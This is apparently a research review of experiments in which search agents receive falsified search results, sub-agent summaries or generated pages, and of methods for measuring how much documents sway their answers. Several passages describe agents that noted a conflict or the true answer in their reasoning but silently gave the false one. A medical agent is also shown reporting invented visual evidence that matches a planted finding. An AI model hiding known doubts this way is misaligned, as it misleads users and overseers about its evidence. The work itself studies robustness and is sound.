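For the closed-book baseline, Yang and colleagues asked each question three times. On average, 54.7% of the answers were correct. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly at least twice. On known questions, the average adoption rate for confusable values was still 56.4%. Without search, all 14 models correctly answered that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier but did not orbit.

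The override rate is more informative here than the adoption rate, because many of the confusable values used to be correct. A model with older training data may remember Scholz as the current chancellor and would give that name whatever the search returned. Yang and colleagues do not report how often models gave the false value without search, so some adoptions may come from outdated memories that matched the edit. Outdated memory can rarely explain an override, since the model had just shown that it knew the current answer.

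Yang and colleagues then split the results for confusable values by how quickly the answer changes, pooling all models:

| Type of fact | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slow-changing | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast-changing | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Adoption rises by 17 points from the top row to the bottom one, while the override rate barely changes. Most of the rise must therefore come from questions that the models could not reliably answer on their own, where adopting the search result is usually sensible. The agents knew that the date was 21 April 2026, so an agent asked for an actor's latest film should trust several recent search results over its own training data. Much of the 76.6% is therefore not evidence of overreliance.

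The flat override rate is harder to interpret. A careful reader should give up a remembered answer more easily if the fact may have changed since, which would raise the rate for changeable facts. But the false value for a changeable fact is often the previous answer, and a model that knows the new answer may also know that the old one is out of date, which would lower the rate. The two effects could cancel out, and the rate changed in opposite directions for individual models. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate rose from 17.4% on never-changing facts to 34.4% on fast-changing ones, as expected of a careful reader, while GPT-5.4-nano's fell from 86.3% to 66.1%.

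Earlier studies with small models also disagreed about whether a document overrides changeable facts more easily than fixed ones. In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran two of these studies, DYNAMICQA and MULAN, and applied each study's method to the other's questions. The answer depended strongly on which questions they used. A single figure for "changeable facts" may therefore not hold for other questions or other ways of choosing false values.

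### Stronger models and harder questions

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four more capable models on 90 of the questions, using confusable values. Each model answered each question once without search and once with the rewritten results. The last column is the share of runs in which the false value reached the agent, multiplied by the adoption rate.

| Model | False value reached the agent | Adoption rate | Override rate | Reached and adopted, out of all 90 |
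|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 49% |

The four models' override rates of 33% to 40% are well below the 56.4% average for the 14 models in the main test, though Gemini 3.7 Flash had a lower rate than all four, at 21.3% on the full set. The sample is too small to rank them. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

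Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate in this table but shares the lowest figure in the last column. It received the false value in only 60% of runs, probably because it often answered without searching, while Grok 4.6 received it in every run. An adoption rate calculated only over exposed runs doesn't reflect this difference, even though answering without searching is the most direct way to rely on memory.

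*When Tools Lie* (2026) also found that stronger models lost less accuracy. It gave Claude models plausible but false tool results on mathematical problems. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points for Haiku and by 18.5 points for the more capable Sonnet, in about 30 trials per condition.

Most FreshQA questions need only one fact, but research often means combining several. Yang and colleagues therefore tested three models on 60 MuSiQue questions, which take two to four linked steps to answer, and again replaced the answer in the search results. Adoption averaged 58.9% and the override rate averaged 47.3%, meaning the false answer displaced nearly half of the correct ones. Both rates were lower than the same models' FreshQA averages of about 74% and 61%. The larger of the two GPT-OSS models had a higher override rate than the smaller one (65.8% against 50.0%), but with 60 questions and single runs,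 that difference may be chance.

A false fact can also lead to a wrong answer even when the later steps are correct. In another test, agents had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. They had a code tool for the calculation. Six models solved 98.4% of the problems when search and the code tool both returned accurate results, but only 19.8% when both returned false ones. Agents used the false fact from the search in 62.6% of the runs in which they received it.

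### Doubt in the reasoning and none in the answer

An agent that adopts a false answer may still have noticed something wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models produced just before giving a confusable false value as their answer. The two Qwen models expose their full reasoning, but OpenAI and Google provide only summaries, and for many runs they provide no readable text.

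| Model | Runs with readable reasoning | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the true answer | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 731 of 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 670 of 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 445 of 821 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 418 of 639 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43 of 519 | 62.8% | 7.0% | 0% |
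| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 116 of 387 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0% |

The Qwen figures are the most reliable because no reasoning is missing, but they may still overstate doubt. The model that labelled the reasoning agreed with human annotators on 87.8% of a sample, and most of its errors were marking conflicts where the annotators saw none. Its definition of a conflict also included complaints about formatting and disagreements between sources.

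Mentions of the true answer are easier to interpret. In more than a quarter of the runs where the larger Qwen model adopted the false answer, it had already written down the correct one. Following the search results anyway can be defensible when they all agree. Not telling the user about the conflict is harder to defend, especially since the agent had already stated it.

Across all 14 models and all three kinds of edit in the search test, only 5.3% of the 18,139 answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user about it. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced three quarters of those warnings, with one in 53.3% of its answers that adopted a false value. The rate for the other 13 models combined was 1.4%.

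The answer format may have discouraged warnings. The instructions told agents to end with a line reading "FINAL ANSWER" and a short answer. Agents could write a caveat above that line, as Muse often did, but nothing prompted them to. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more extreme example of format limiting disclosure. In 887 runs, agents settled a conflict between two sources by calling a tool, and in 98.8% of these they wrote no accompanying text. A long report has more room for a caveat, so the rate of warnings in short answers may not carry over to whole reports. Later experiments tested whole reports directly.

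Other experiments have found the same gap between reasoning and answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words relating to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 0.5% they appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning. The share with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so models that reason do not inevitably omit the hint from their answers.

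An agent can also report evidence for the false claim instead of expressing doubt. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) had agents assess a medical image and then showed them a false finding. One agent first described the diaphragm on a chest image as normally curved. After reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the curve was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. In ten of the eleven groups of cases where agents followed a false finding, none of their written explanations mentioned a disagreement. A reader who saw only the final explanation would think the agent had relied on the image.

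### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence to the instructions would make agents more careful. The table gives averages for six models in the search test.

| Added instruction | Correct answers when the results are correct | Adoption of confusable values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare the results with what you already know | 90.9% | 67.6% |
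| If the results conflict with what you know, search for independent counterevidence | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| If the evidence is inconsistent, report the competing claims | 93.3% | 72.0% |

Yang and colleagues favour the instruction to search again because it reduced adoption without lowering accuracy. The reduction was small, but a large one was unlikely because the software also rewrote whatever agents found when they looked for independent evidence. On the real web, a second search might turn up the true answer, so the test probably underestimates how much verification can help.

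The instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered average accuracy almost entirely because of one model. Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five changed by less than one point. Qwen3-30B also seems to have stopped searching on many questions. It saw the false value in 204 of 418 runs (49%), compared with 90% under the original instructions. When it did see the false value, it adopted it almost as often as before (77.9% of the time, down from 81.9%), but adoption across all runs roughly halved, from 74% to 38%. The instruction mainly made this model rely on memory instead of search, which lowered its accuracy when the search results were right.

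The researchers also attached labels to the search results and told agents to take them into account. A "Low" reliability label lowered average adoption to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% for no label. Adoption differed little between results labeled as coming from Reuters (72.2%) and from the social network X (71.1%). When agents weren't told to consider the labels, none of the average differences was statistically significant.

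These findings leave open whether agents can tell a good source from a bad one. All the search results in a run carried the same label, so an agent that distrusted them had no better-rated result to turn to. The software also kept the original domains in the web addresses, so a result labelled "Reuters" could visibly come from another site. A fairer test of source labels would include a trusted source and an untrusted one that disagree.

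### False claims in a sub-agent's summary

Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent delegates its reading. They used 45 documents: 15 well-known papers, 15 papers published after the models' training and 15 nineteenth-century novels. The main agent had to summarise three documents and could send each one to a sub-agent, which returned a five-sentence summary without the original text. The researchers had prepared these summaries and replaced one central claim in each. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. In its summary, the researchers wrote that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention.

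On average, agents passed on the false claim in 40.1% of cases, and in 26.8% of the cases where they could state the true claim without help. These rates are lower than in the search test partly because a summary can leave a claim out. Six of the models included the true claim only 68.1% of the time when they received accurate summaries. When they received altered summaries, they included the false claim 39.0% of the time, a little over half as often.

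Agents adopted the false claim in 24.0% of cases for the well-known papers, 40.8% for the novels and 55.4% for the recent papers. The rate for recent papers is probably the closest to what would happen in ordinary research, where people mostly want to know about documents the model can't recall.

In a harder version, agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long texts from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. When one decisive sentence in the report supported a wrong option, seven models chose that option 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but this is weak evidence that the reports displaced knowledge. Without the report, the models answered only 40.3% of these four-option questions correctly on average, and guessing would give 25%. Many of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky guesses, which an agent should give up when it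 receives a report.

Delegation can also split two contradictory claims between agents. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), teams of agents under a policy that the paper calls "Required" detected 34.2% of factual conflicts when one agent had read both claims, and 10.0% when different agents had read one each. Without the policy the gap was much smaller, 22.5% against 18.9%. The teams missed most conflicts even when one agent had read both claims.

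## Replacing the search engine with generated pages

An experimenter who rewrites live search results, as Yang and colleagues did, still depends on what the search engine returns. The live web may also contain the test questions and their answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Other researchers have therefore cut the agent off from the web and had a language model write a page in response to each query. This lets them control everything the agent reads, but how realistic the pages are depends on the model.

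### One generated page per search

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, built such a simulator with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. For each scenario they chose three probabilities: that a page looks trustworthy, that it is relevant to the query, and that its claims are factually correct. Each search then goes through three steps:

1. The simulator draws a yes-or-no label for each property. If factuality is set to 80%, every page has an 80% chance of being correct.
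2. It turns the labels into instructions for Gemma. For a correct page, Gemma receives the evidence that the dataset supplies for the question. For a false page, it is told to introduce "severe factual errors that would make the document completely wrong". An untrustworthy page gets the address of a known junk site and a clickbait style, and an irrelevant page covers the topic of a different question.
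3. Gemma writes one paragraph of about 100 words, which the agent receives with a title and a web address.

In one example, the agent searches for Claude Debussy's innovations in orchestral colour. The correct page describes him as a French composer central to musical impressionism. The false page describes him as a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. The untrustworthy page has the facts right but begins "OMG you won't believe".

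Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six versions of small open search agents. Each system answered 200 questions from each of two datasets in seven scenarios. One scenario had only good pages. Each of the other six lowered one of three properties to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%. That makes 12 × 2 × 200 × 7 = 33,600 runs, each with up to 100 searches. GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was correct, incorrect or an abstention. Runs that used up their searches or ended without a properly marked answer were counted separately.

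### When every page is wrong

The two datasets differ in how much a model is likely to have memorized. HotpotQA questions combine facts from a few Wikipedia articles. BrowseComp-Plus questions ask for something obscure that meets a long list of conditions, and usually take many searches to answer.

With factuality at 0%, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while the average across all systems on BrowseComp-Plus was 0.3%. The closed-book baseline explains most of this difference. Without search, the same system answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and no other system scored above 2% on BrowseComp-Plus.

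The table compares the two conditions on HotpotQA. The approximate figures come from the combined results for both datasets. They should be accurate to within about two points because almost none of the correct answers were to BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| System | Correct without search | Correct with only false pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 61.0% | about 58% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 65.5% | 60% |
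| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 68.5% | about 48% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 56.0% | about 47% |
| Search-R1 | 32.0% | about 21% |
| AutoRefine | 25.0% | about 13% |
| SpiqaDR | 21.0% | about 10% |

GPT-5-mini at low and medium effort did almost as well with false pages as without them, while the small open agents lost a third to a half of their correct answers. GPT-5-mini at high effort also had a large drop in accuracy, but mainly because it kept searching. Across both datasets, it used up its 100 searches in 64% of runs and gave a wrong answer in only 8%.

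The scenario with irrelevant pages makes a useful comparison, because those pages don't contradict anything the model remembers. These are averages over the 12 systems:

| Outcome | HotpotQA, irrelevant pages | HotpotQA, false pages | BrowseComp-Plus, irrelevant pages | BrowseComp-Plus, false pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35.0% | 33.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Incorrect | 29.2% | 43.7% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
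| Abstained | 15.4% | 11.0% | 32.4% | 33.5% |
| Out of searches or no marked answer | 20.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

The systems gave nearly as many correct HotpotQA answers with false pages as with irrelevant ones. The false pages mainly caused wrong answers in runs that would otherwise have ended with an abstention or no answer. This suggests that agents mostly believed the false pages when they had no answer of their own. However, false pages may also have replaced some correct answers that the agents remembered. More runs reached an answer with false pages, and correct answers in those additional runs could have offset such losses in the averages.

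### Robustness or recall

Like retention in an edit test, a correct answer in the all-false scenario may mean that the agent rightly rejected the pages or that it ignored them. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may reflect either robustness or contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's material in training. Their main score doesn't distinguish between them:

- 1 for a correct answer
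- 1 − ρ for abstaining or running out of searches
- 0 for an incorrect answer or no marked answer

Here ρ is the product of the shares of pages that are trustworthy, relevant and factual. When every page is false, ρ is zero, so an agent earns full marks either by abstaining or by reciting the answer from memory. GPT-5-mini at high effort averaged 0.96 across the three scenarios that each set one property to 0%, with only 27% of its answers correct. The score is reasonable if the aim is to avoid misleading users, but it does not measure whether an agent uses its sources.

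Other results suggest that the GPT-5 agents did read the pages. When the pages were accurate but came from junk sites, GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in 63% of runs, up from 32% with good pages. The GPT-5 agents also named particular sources in their queries more often, as if looking for better ones. Search-R1's accuracy barely changed, at 79.0% with junk sites and 80.2% with credible ones. Robustness is therefore a more plausible explanation for the GPT-5 agents than for Search-R1, although these results do not show which individual answers came from memory.

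Some of the errors were also easy to spot. Anyone who knows a little about Debussy would rightly reject the harpsichord page. Human annotators who checked a sample of the pages reported that prior knowledge made some errors easy to recognise, but that others would seem plausible to a non-specialist. The 60% result is therefore weak evidence about subtler errors, such as the easily confused values that Yang and colleagues used.

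Gemma wrote each false page separately, so the pages could contradict each other. An agent that searched twice could get two different wrong answers, which would give it good reason to distrust both. DeepStress also can't measure an adoption rate, because it has no fixed false value for each question, and a wrong answer may come from a page or be the agent's own mistake.

When half the pages are false, an agent that searches several times can look for the answer that recurs, because the false pages disagree with one another while the correct ones draw on the same evidence. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 81% of all questions correctly with correct pages and 68% when half were false. Search-R1, which usually searches only a few times, fell from 80% to 51%.

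The annotators' judgments matched the intended factuality label 85.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned pages that were meant to be correct, which annotators rejected in 13 of 69 judgments. They agreed that the false pages were false in 30 of 31. Errors in the supposedly correct pages would lower scores in the reliable scenarios rather than in the all-false scenario. However, the annotators judged each page as a whole, so their judgments don't show whether a false page changed the one fact that the question depends on.

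Returning one page per search makes the experiment easier to control but less realistic. A real search engine returns several results, which an agent can compare before deciding what to believe. In DeepStress, an agent has to search again to get a second source. The simulator also never returns a long page with one wrong number among many correct ones, as edit tests usually do.

Researchers also have to repeat the closed-book baseline for each new model. Rousseau and colleagues describe BrowseComp-Plus as too recent for current models to know, which holds for the models they tested. But in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six newer models working without tools answered between 20% and 44.5% of questions from BrowseComp, the benchmark behind BrowseComp-Plus. The scoring was generous, since a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right, but researchers can no longer assume that closed-book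 results on this benchmark will be near zero.

### Questions set in an invented future

Researchers can prevent models from answering from memory by asking about events that no model could have learned of. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and every model tested answered fewer than 2% of them without tools. Such questions become less useful as newer models learn the facts.

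Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, made up the facts instead. Their framework, Mind-ParaWorld, takes pairs of real names, such as two footballers or two camera brands, and has a model write questions about their future. A second model writes a fixed list of "atomic facts", each a single piece of information, from which the answer follows. A third model acts as the search engine and must not contradict the list. An automated check removed 392 of the 2,000 questions, leaving 1,608 across 19 domains.

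One question compares two footballers in the 2027–28 Premier League season. For Bruno Guimarães, the agent has to divide the fouls he suffers by his key passes. For Rúben Dias, it divides interceptions by fouls committed. The agent makes four searches and finds the values 90, 75, 27 and 15. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.8, so the answer is Dias.

Each search returns four news snippets. If the query asks for one attribute of one person or thing and matches an atomic fact, at least one snippet contains that fact. If the query combines several things, such as "which player has the higher ratio", the agent receives only loosely related commentary, so it can't get the answer by pasting in the whole question.

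Chen and colleagues tested models in three settings. In setting A, the model received all the atomic facts and could not search. In setting B, it had to search but received advice on how to write queries. In setting C, it searched without advice. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the last column shows how many of the necessary facts the agent found in setting C.

| Model | A: facts supplied | B: search with advice | C: search without advice | Facts found in C |
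|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 33.2% | 19.2% |

The models could work out most answers once they had the facts, so their main difficulty was finding them. Many also stopped searching too early. Qwen3-32B made about two searches per question in setting C, even when the question required 11 or more facts.

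Some of the difficulty comes from the simulator's rules. Only 12% of GPT-5's queries returned a needed fact, but a real search engine often gives useful results for a broad query. Advice on how to write queries more than doubled Tongyi DeepResearch's score, so agents would probably do better on a search engine that behaved as they expected. The gap between settings A and C therefore overstates how bad these agents are at ordinary search.

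None of the three settings is a closed-book baseline, but one weak model's score gives a rough idea of how often guessing works. In one version of setting B, Youtu Agent 7B made about one search per 50 questions and got 5.5% right. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two clubs had the higher total. Most of the better models' correct answers must have come from the search results.

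The design also helps to distinguish numbers a model invents from numbers it remembers. An unsupported number in an ordinary report could be either, but a model can't remember a number made up for the test. One agent had to compare basketball player De'Aaron Fox's shooting percentages with a certain opponent on and off the court. After four unsuccessful searches, it estimated the difference at 15 to 20 percentage points and said that this was an estimate. The made-up answer was 19.9 points, so the estimate was close, but it can't have come from memory.

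The separation from memory is still imperfect because the names are real. In the Fox example, the generated news places him with the Sacramento Kings, a team he left in February 2025. If an agent's training data includes that move, the agent could discount the results, even though the data can't include the statistics. Some questions also concern the 2026–27 season, which has now begun, so later models may be trained on real events that conflict with the invented ones.

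### Pairing each invented task with a real one

A low score in an invented world is hard to interpret. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, point out that the task may be too difficult, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on. They therefore built two versions of the same collection of more than 6,000 linked pages. One uses real names and the other replaces them consistently, so that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes "Caleb Ardent". The facts and links have the same structure in both, so the difference in scores measures how much familiarity helps:

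Knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, the advantage was about 20 points on questions that combine several facts. A single round of retrieval raised scores in both versions but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between reasoning and retrieval narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. When Gu and colleagues supplied the right pages among distractors, the models did as well or better with invented names. Familiarity therefore seems to have helped mainly with finding pages. Part of the advantage may come from the search tool, which used GPT-5-mini to index and retrieve the pages.

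*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used pairs to study reading without search. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing names, numbers and dates under rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article mentions 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people checked it, which took about 200 hours.

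All nine models were less accurate on the fictitious versions. The overall drop ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma-4-26B to 5.3 for OLMo-3-7B-Think, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. On questions that required reasoning and whose answer changed with the replacements, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The largest drop on any question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. Familiarity helped here even though the models had the whole text, but it did not help in the comparable test by Gu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement.

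The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake. Tighidet and colleagues call how often this happens the shortcut rate, and it was between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions. They also tested four models on articles that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, which is close to an ordinary edit test. The shortcut rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

The shortcut rate is the share of a model's wrong answers to each question that matched the real answer, averaged over all questions, with a question counted as zero if the model never got it wrong. The rate therefore understates how often a mistake came from memory. If a model made mistakes on only a fifth of the questions, a rate of 2% would mean an average of 10% on those questions. The rate is still an upper limit on retention, because the real answer can't have replaced the altered one in a larger share of all cases.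 With real names in the text, retention was at most about 3%. The models had been told to use only the document, so the rate might be higher for an agent without that instruction.

Most of the drop in accuracy must have another cause, which Tighidet and colleagues did not identify. Conflict with memory may explain a small part of the difficulty when real and fictitious details are mixed. As the researchers replaced more details, accuracy was usually lowest when 50% to 80% were fictitious. In six of seven models, it then recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all the details were fictitious, which is too small a change to establish that conflict was responsible.

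Tighidet and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks that compared fictitious texts with unrelated real ones. In CofCA, for example, the two sets had different passages and questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain the lower scores on the fictitious set. Researchers also couldn't check whether a wrong answer came from memory, because the fictitious questions had no matching real answers to compare it with.

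The same criticism applies to Mind-ParaWorld. Its questions have no real-world versions, so it is impossible to tell from MindWatcher's 38.6% how much better it would have done with familiar facts. HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus are not matched either, because BrowseComp-Plus questions are harder as well as less familiar. Without the closed-book baseline, the contrast between the datasets would be weak evidence of memory.

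### What an invented world can't measure

An invented world tests only whether the agent searches for the right information, recognises it in the results and combines it correctly. It can't measure override or retention rates, because the model has no answer of its own for a document to displace.

Mind-ParaWorld is well suited to that purpose because an agent can hardly succeed without finding the facts. But success there doesn't predict how the agent will use a page about something it already knows. It might read carefully about the 2027–28 football season because it has nothing else to go on, then write a famous dam's opening year from memory without checking the page it cites. To test for this, an experimenter has to change a fact that the agent could have supplied from memory.

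## Removing or changing a document partway through a search

What an agent reads at one step affects what it looks for next, which complicates the edit test. Suppose a page about the dam names its engineer, and the experimenter changes the name. The agent then searches for the wrong engineer and reads different pages than it did in the original run. A difference between the two reports could come from the edited sentence or from any page that only one of the runs opened.

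Runs also differ when nobody edits anything. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, gave an agent 739 questions to answer from product documentation, ten times each, with the same model, documents and settings. The agent found the right page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%. In about a quarter of all pairs of runs, the two answers differed in substance. In 43.9% of these pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched, and in 20.1% the first difference was simply how many searches the agent sent out at the start.

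Search engines add variation of their own. *DR Tulu* (2025) sent the same queries to Google twice within a short time and found that the two top-ten lists shared about 7.67 results on average. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, which gave Google's research agent the same prompt ten times, also counted how often two reports cited the same web address for the same person, organisation or other entity. A typical pair of reports shared 4 such combinations out of 678. An experimenter who edits a page cited in the first report therefore can't count on the second run using that page.

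### The total effect and the effect from a fixed point

To measure the total effect of an edit, the experimenter compares runs in which the search tool serves the edited page from the start with runs in which it serves the original. The experimenter can also take the log of one run, keep every step up to the point where the agent receives the document, change or delete the document there, and let the agent continue. This second method measures the effect with the earlier steps held fixed, but it includes the edit's indirect effects from that point on, since later searches can still change.

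There is a simple relation between these two effects. An edit to a single page can't influence anything the agent does before it reaches that page, so:

Total effect = P(agent reaches the page) × average effect from the point where it reaches the page

If the agent reaches the dam page in 60% of runs, and the edit then raises the probability that the report gives 1979 by an average of 50 percentage points, the total effect is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. This calculation holds if the page stays edited for the rest of the run and the average covers all the ways the agent might have reached the page. Replaying one logged run per question covers only one of those ways.

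Even with the earlier steps fixed, two continuations can differ by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing why agents fail, controls for this with a placebo. It restores the exact state before a step, runs five continuations from a changed action and five from the original (the placebo), and compares their success rates. In a document test, the placebo would be several replays with the original document.

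### Deleting one document at a time

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted each document an agent read, one at a time. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions using up to four Wikipedia searches per question. Each search returned up to ten paragraphs. For each paragraph at each step, the researchers removed it from the results, kept the log up to that point and let the agent continue. They collected 23,322 observations, excluding runs that ended after a single turn.

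One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a paragraph that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That paragraph alone wasn't enough to answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search, where it found her party.

To measure such contributions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each replay with the original run in three ways:

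- Answer: how closely the original answer matched the correct one, minus the same measure for the replay.
- Next query: how highly the results of the agent's next search ranked the paragraphs needed for the answer, again as original minus replay.
- Effort: the number of turns in the replay minus the number in the original run.

A positive value means that the document helped. The researchers rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. A document whose removal changed nothing scores 1.4, with 0.5 for the answer, 0.5 for the next query and 0.4 for effort. The effort score is 0.4 because the observed changes ranged from two fewer turns to three more.

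They also measured how useful each paragraph was on its own, by giving a model the question with and without that paragraph and comparing its answers. The rank correlation between this usefulness and the score from the replays was −0.026, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Removing a paragraph made the run worse for 34% of the paragraphs that had helped on their own and 37% of those that had not. On these figures, whether a paragraph helped to answer the question directly was almost unrelated to whether the agent needed it.

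Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a paragraph "bridge evidence" if removing it hurts the run even though it is not useful on its own. Such paragraphs made up 35.7% of the observations, but the researchers warn that this percentage is not a separate finding. Only 3.3% of all paragraphs were useful on their own, and removal made the run worse for 36.9%, so the share would be 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated. Because so few paragraphs were useful on their own, that measure also varied little, which limited what the correlation could show. The researchers therefore tried a second measure, the search system's relevance scores, on the 9,600 observations for which two such scores agreed. The correlation was again close to zero, at −0.016.

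A more serious problem is that, on average, the deletions very slightly improved the answer and the next query's results, and added 0.13 turns. Individual answers often changed a great deal, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This would be expected if removing any paragraph, whatever it says, can change what the agent does next. The researchers turned off random sampling but did not report placebo replays or a comparison with changes that leave the information intact. If much of the variation arises this way, the estimate that a third of the documents mattered is too high. The noise could also hide a real relation between the two measures.

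The study offers some evidence that a document redirects a search by supplying names for the next query. Names that were more common in relevant paragraphs than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant paragraphs. This fits the Lingle example. But when the researchers looked at all names in bridge paragraphs, using a stricter cut-off for harm, only 3.2% reached the next query, compared with 4.5% for paragraphs that seemed useless on both measures. The study makes a good case that pages can matter by steering the search, but provides only weak evidence of how many do.

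### Replacing, duplicating and removing pairs

Deletion had a much clearer effect when Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, concentrated on passages that the model said it had used. They tested a single round of retrieval and not an agent. Qwen-3 8B answered 200 HotpotQA questions from five passages each, and the researchers then removed one passage, replaced it with another that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it:

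| Change to the chosen passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.5% |
| Removed | 28.5% |
| Replaced | 27.0% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% |

Duplication is a partial control because it changes the length of the prompt without removing information. It left accuracy unchanged, so the large drops in the other two rows most likely come from the lost information. The same control would have made the deletions in *Bridge Evidence* easier to interpret.

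Removing one document at a time misses cases in which either of two documents would be enough. Jain and Vedam examined 51 questions for which the model had received at least two supporting passages. In 13.7% of them, removing either passage alone did not hurt the answer, but removing both did. On one question, which asked for a book series, the model named the right series when it had either an article on *Animorphs* or an article on one of its spin-off books, but named a different series when it had neither.

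Some methods deal with this by testing combinations of documents. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one that uses Shapley values, from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the average difference that adding it makes, across every order in which the documents could be added. Two interchangeable pages each get half the credit, whereas deleting one page at a time would give both none. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten documents, and each may need several replays.

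### Removing all the evidence

An easier way around the problem of interchangeable documents is to remove every document that supports the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents from the search index of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer. The index still contained irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. Because the supporting documents were missing from the start, the test measures their combined effect.

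The table gives pass@4, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts:

| Model | Without search | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that could not find the evidence than with no search tool at all.

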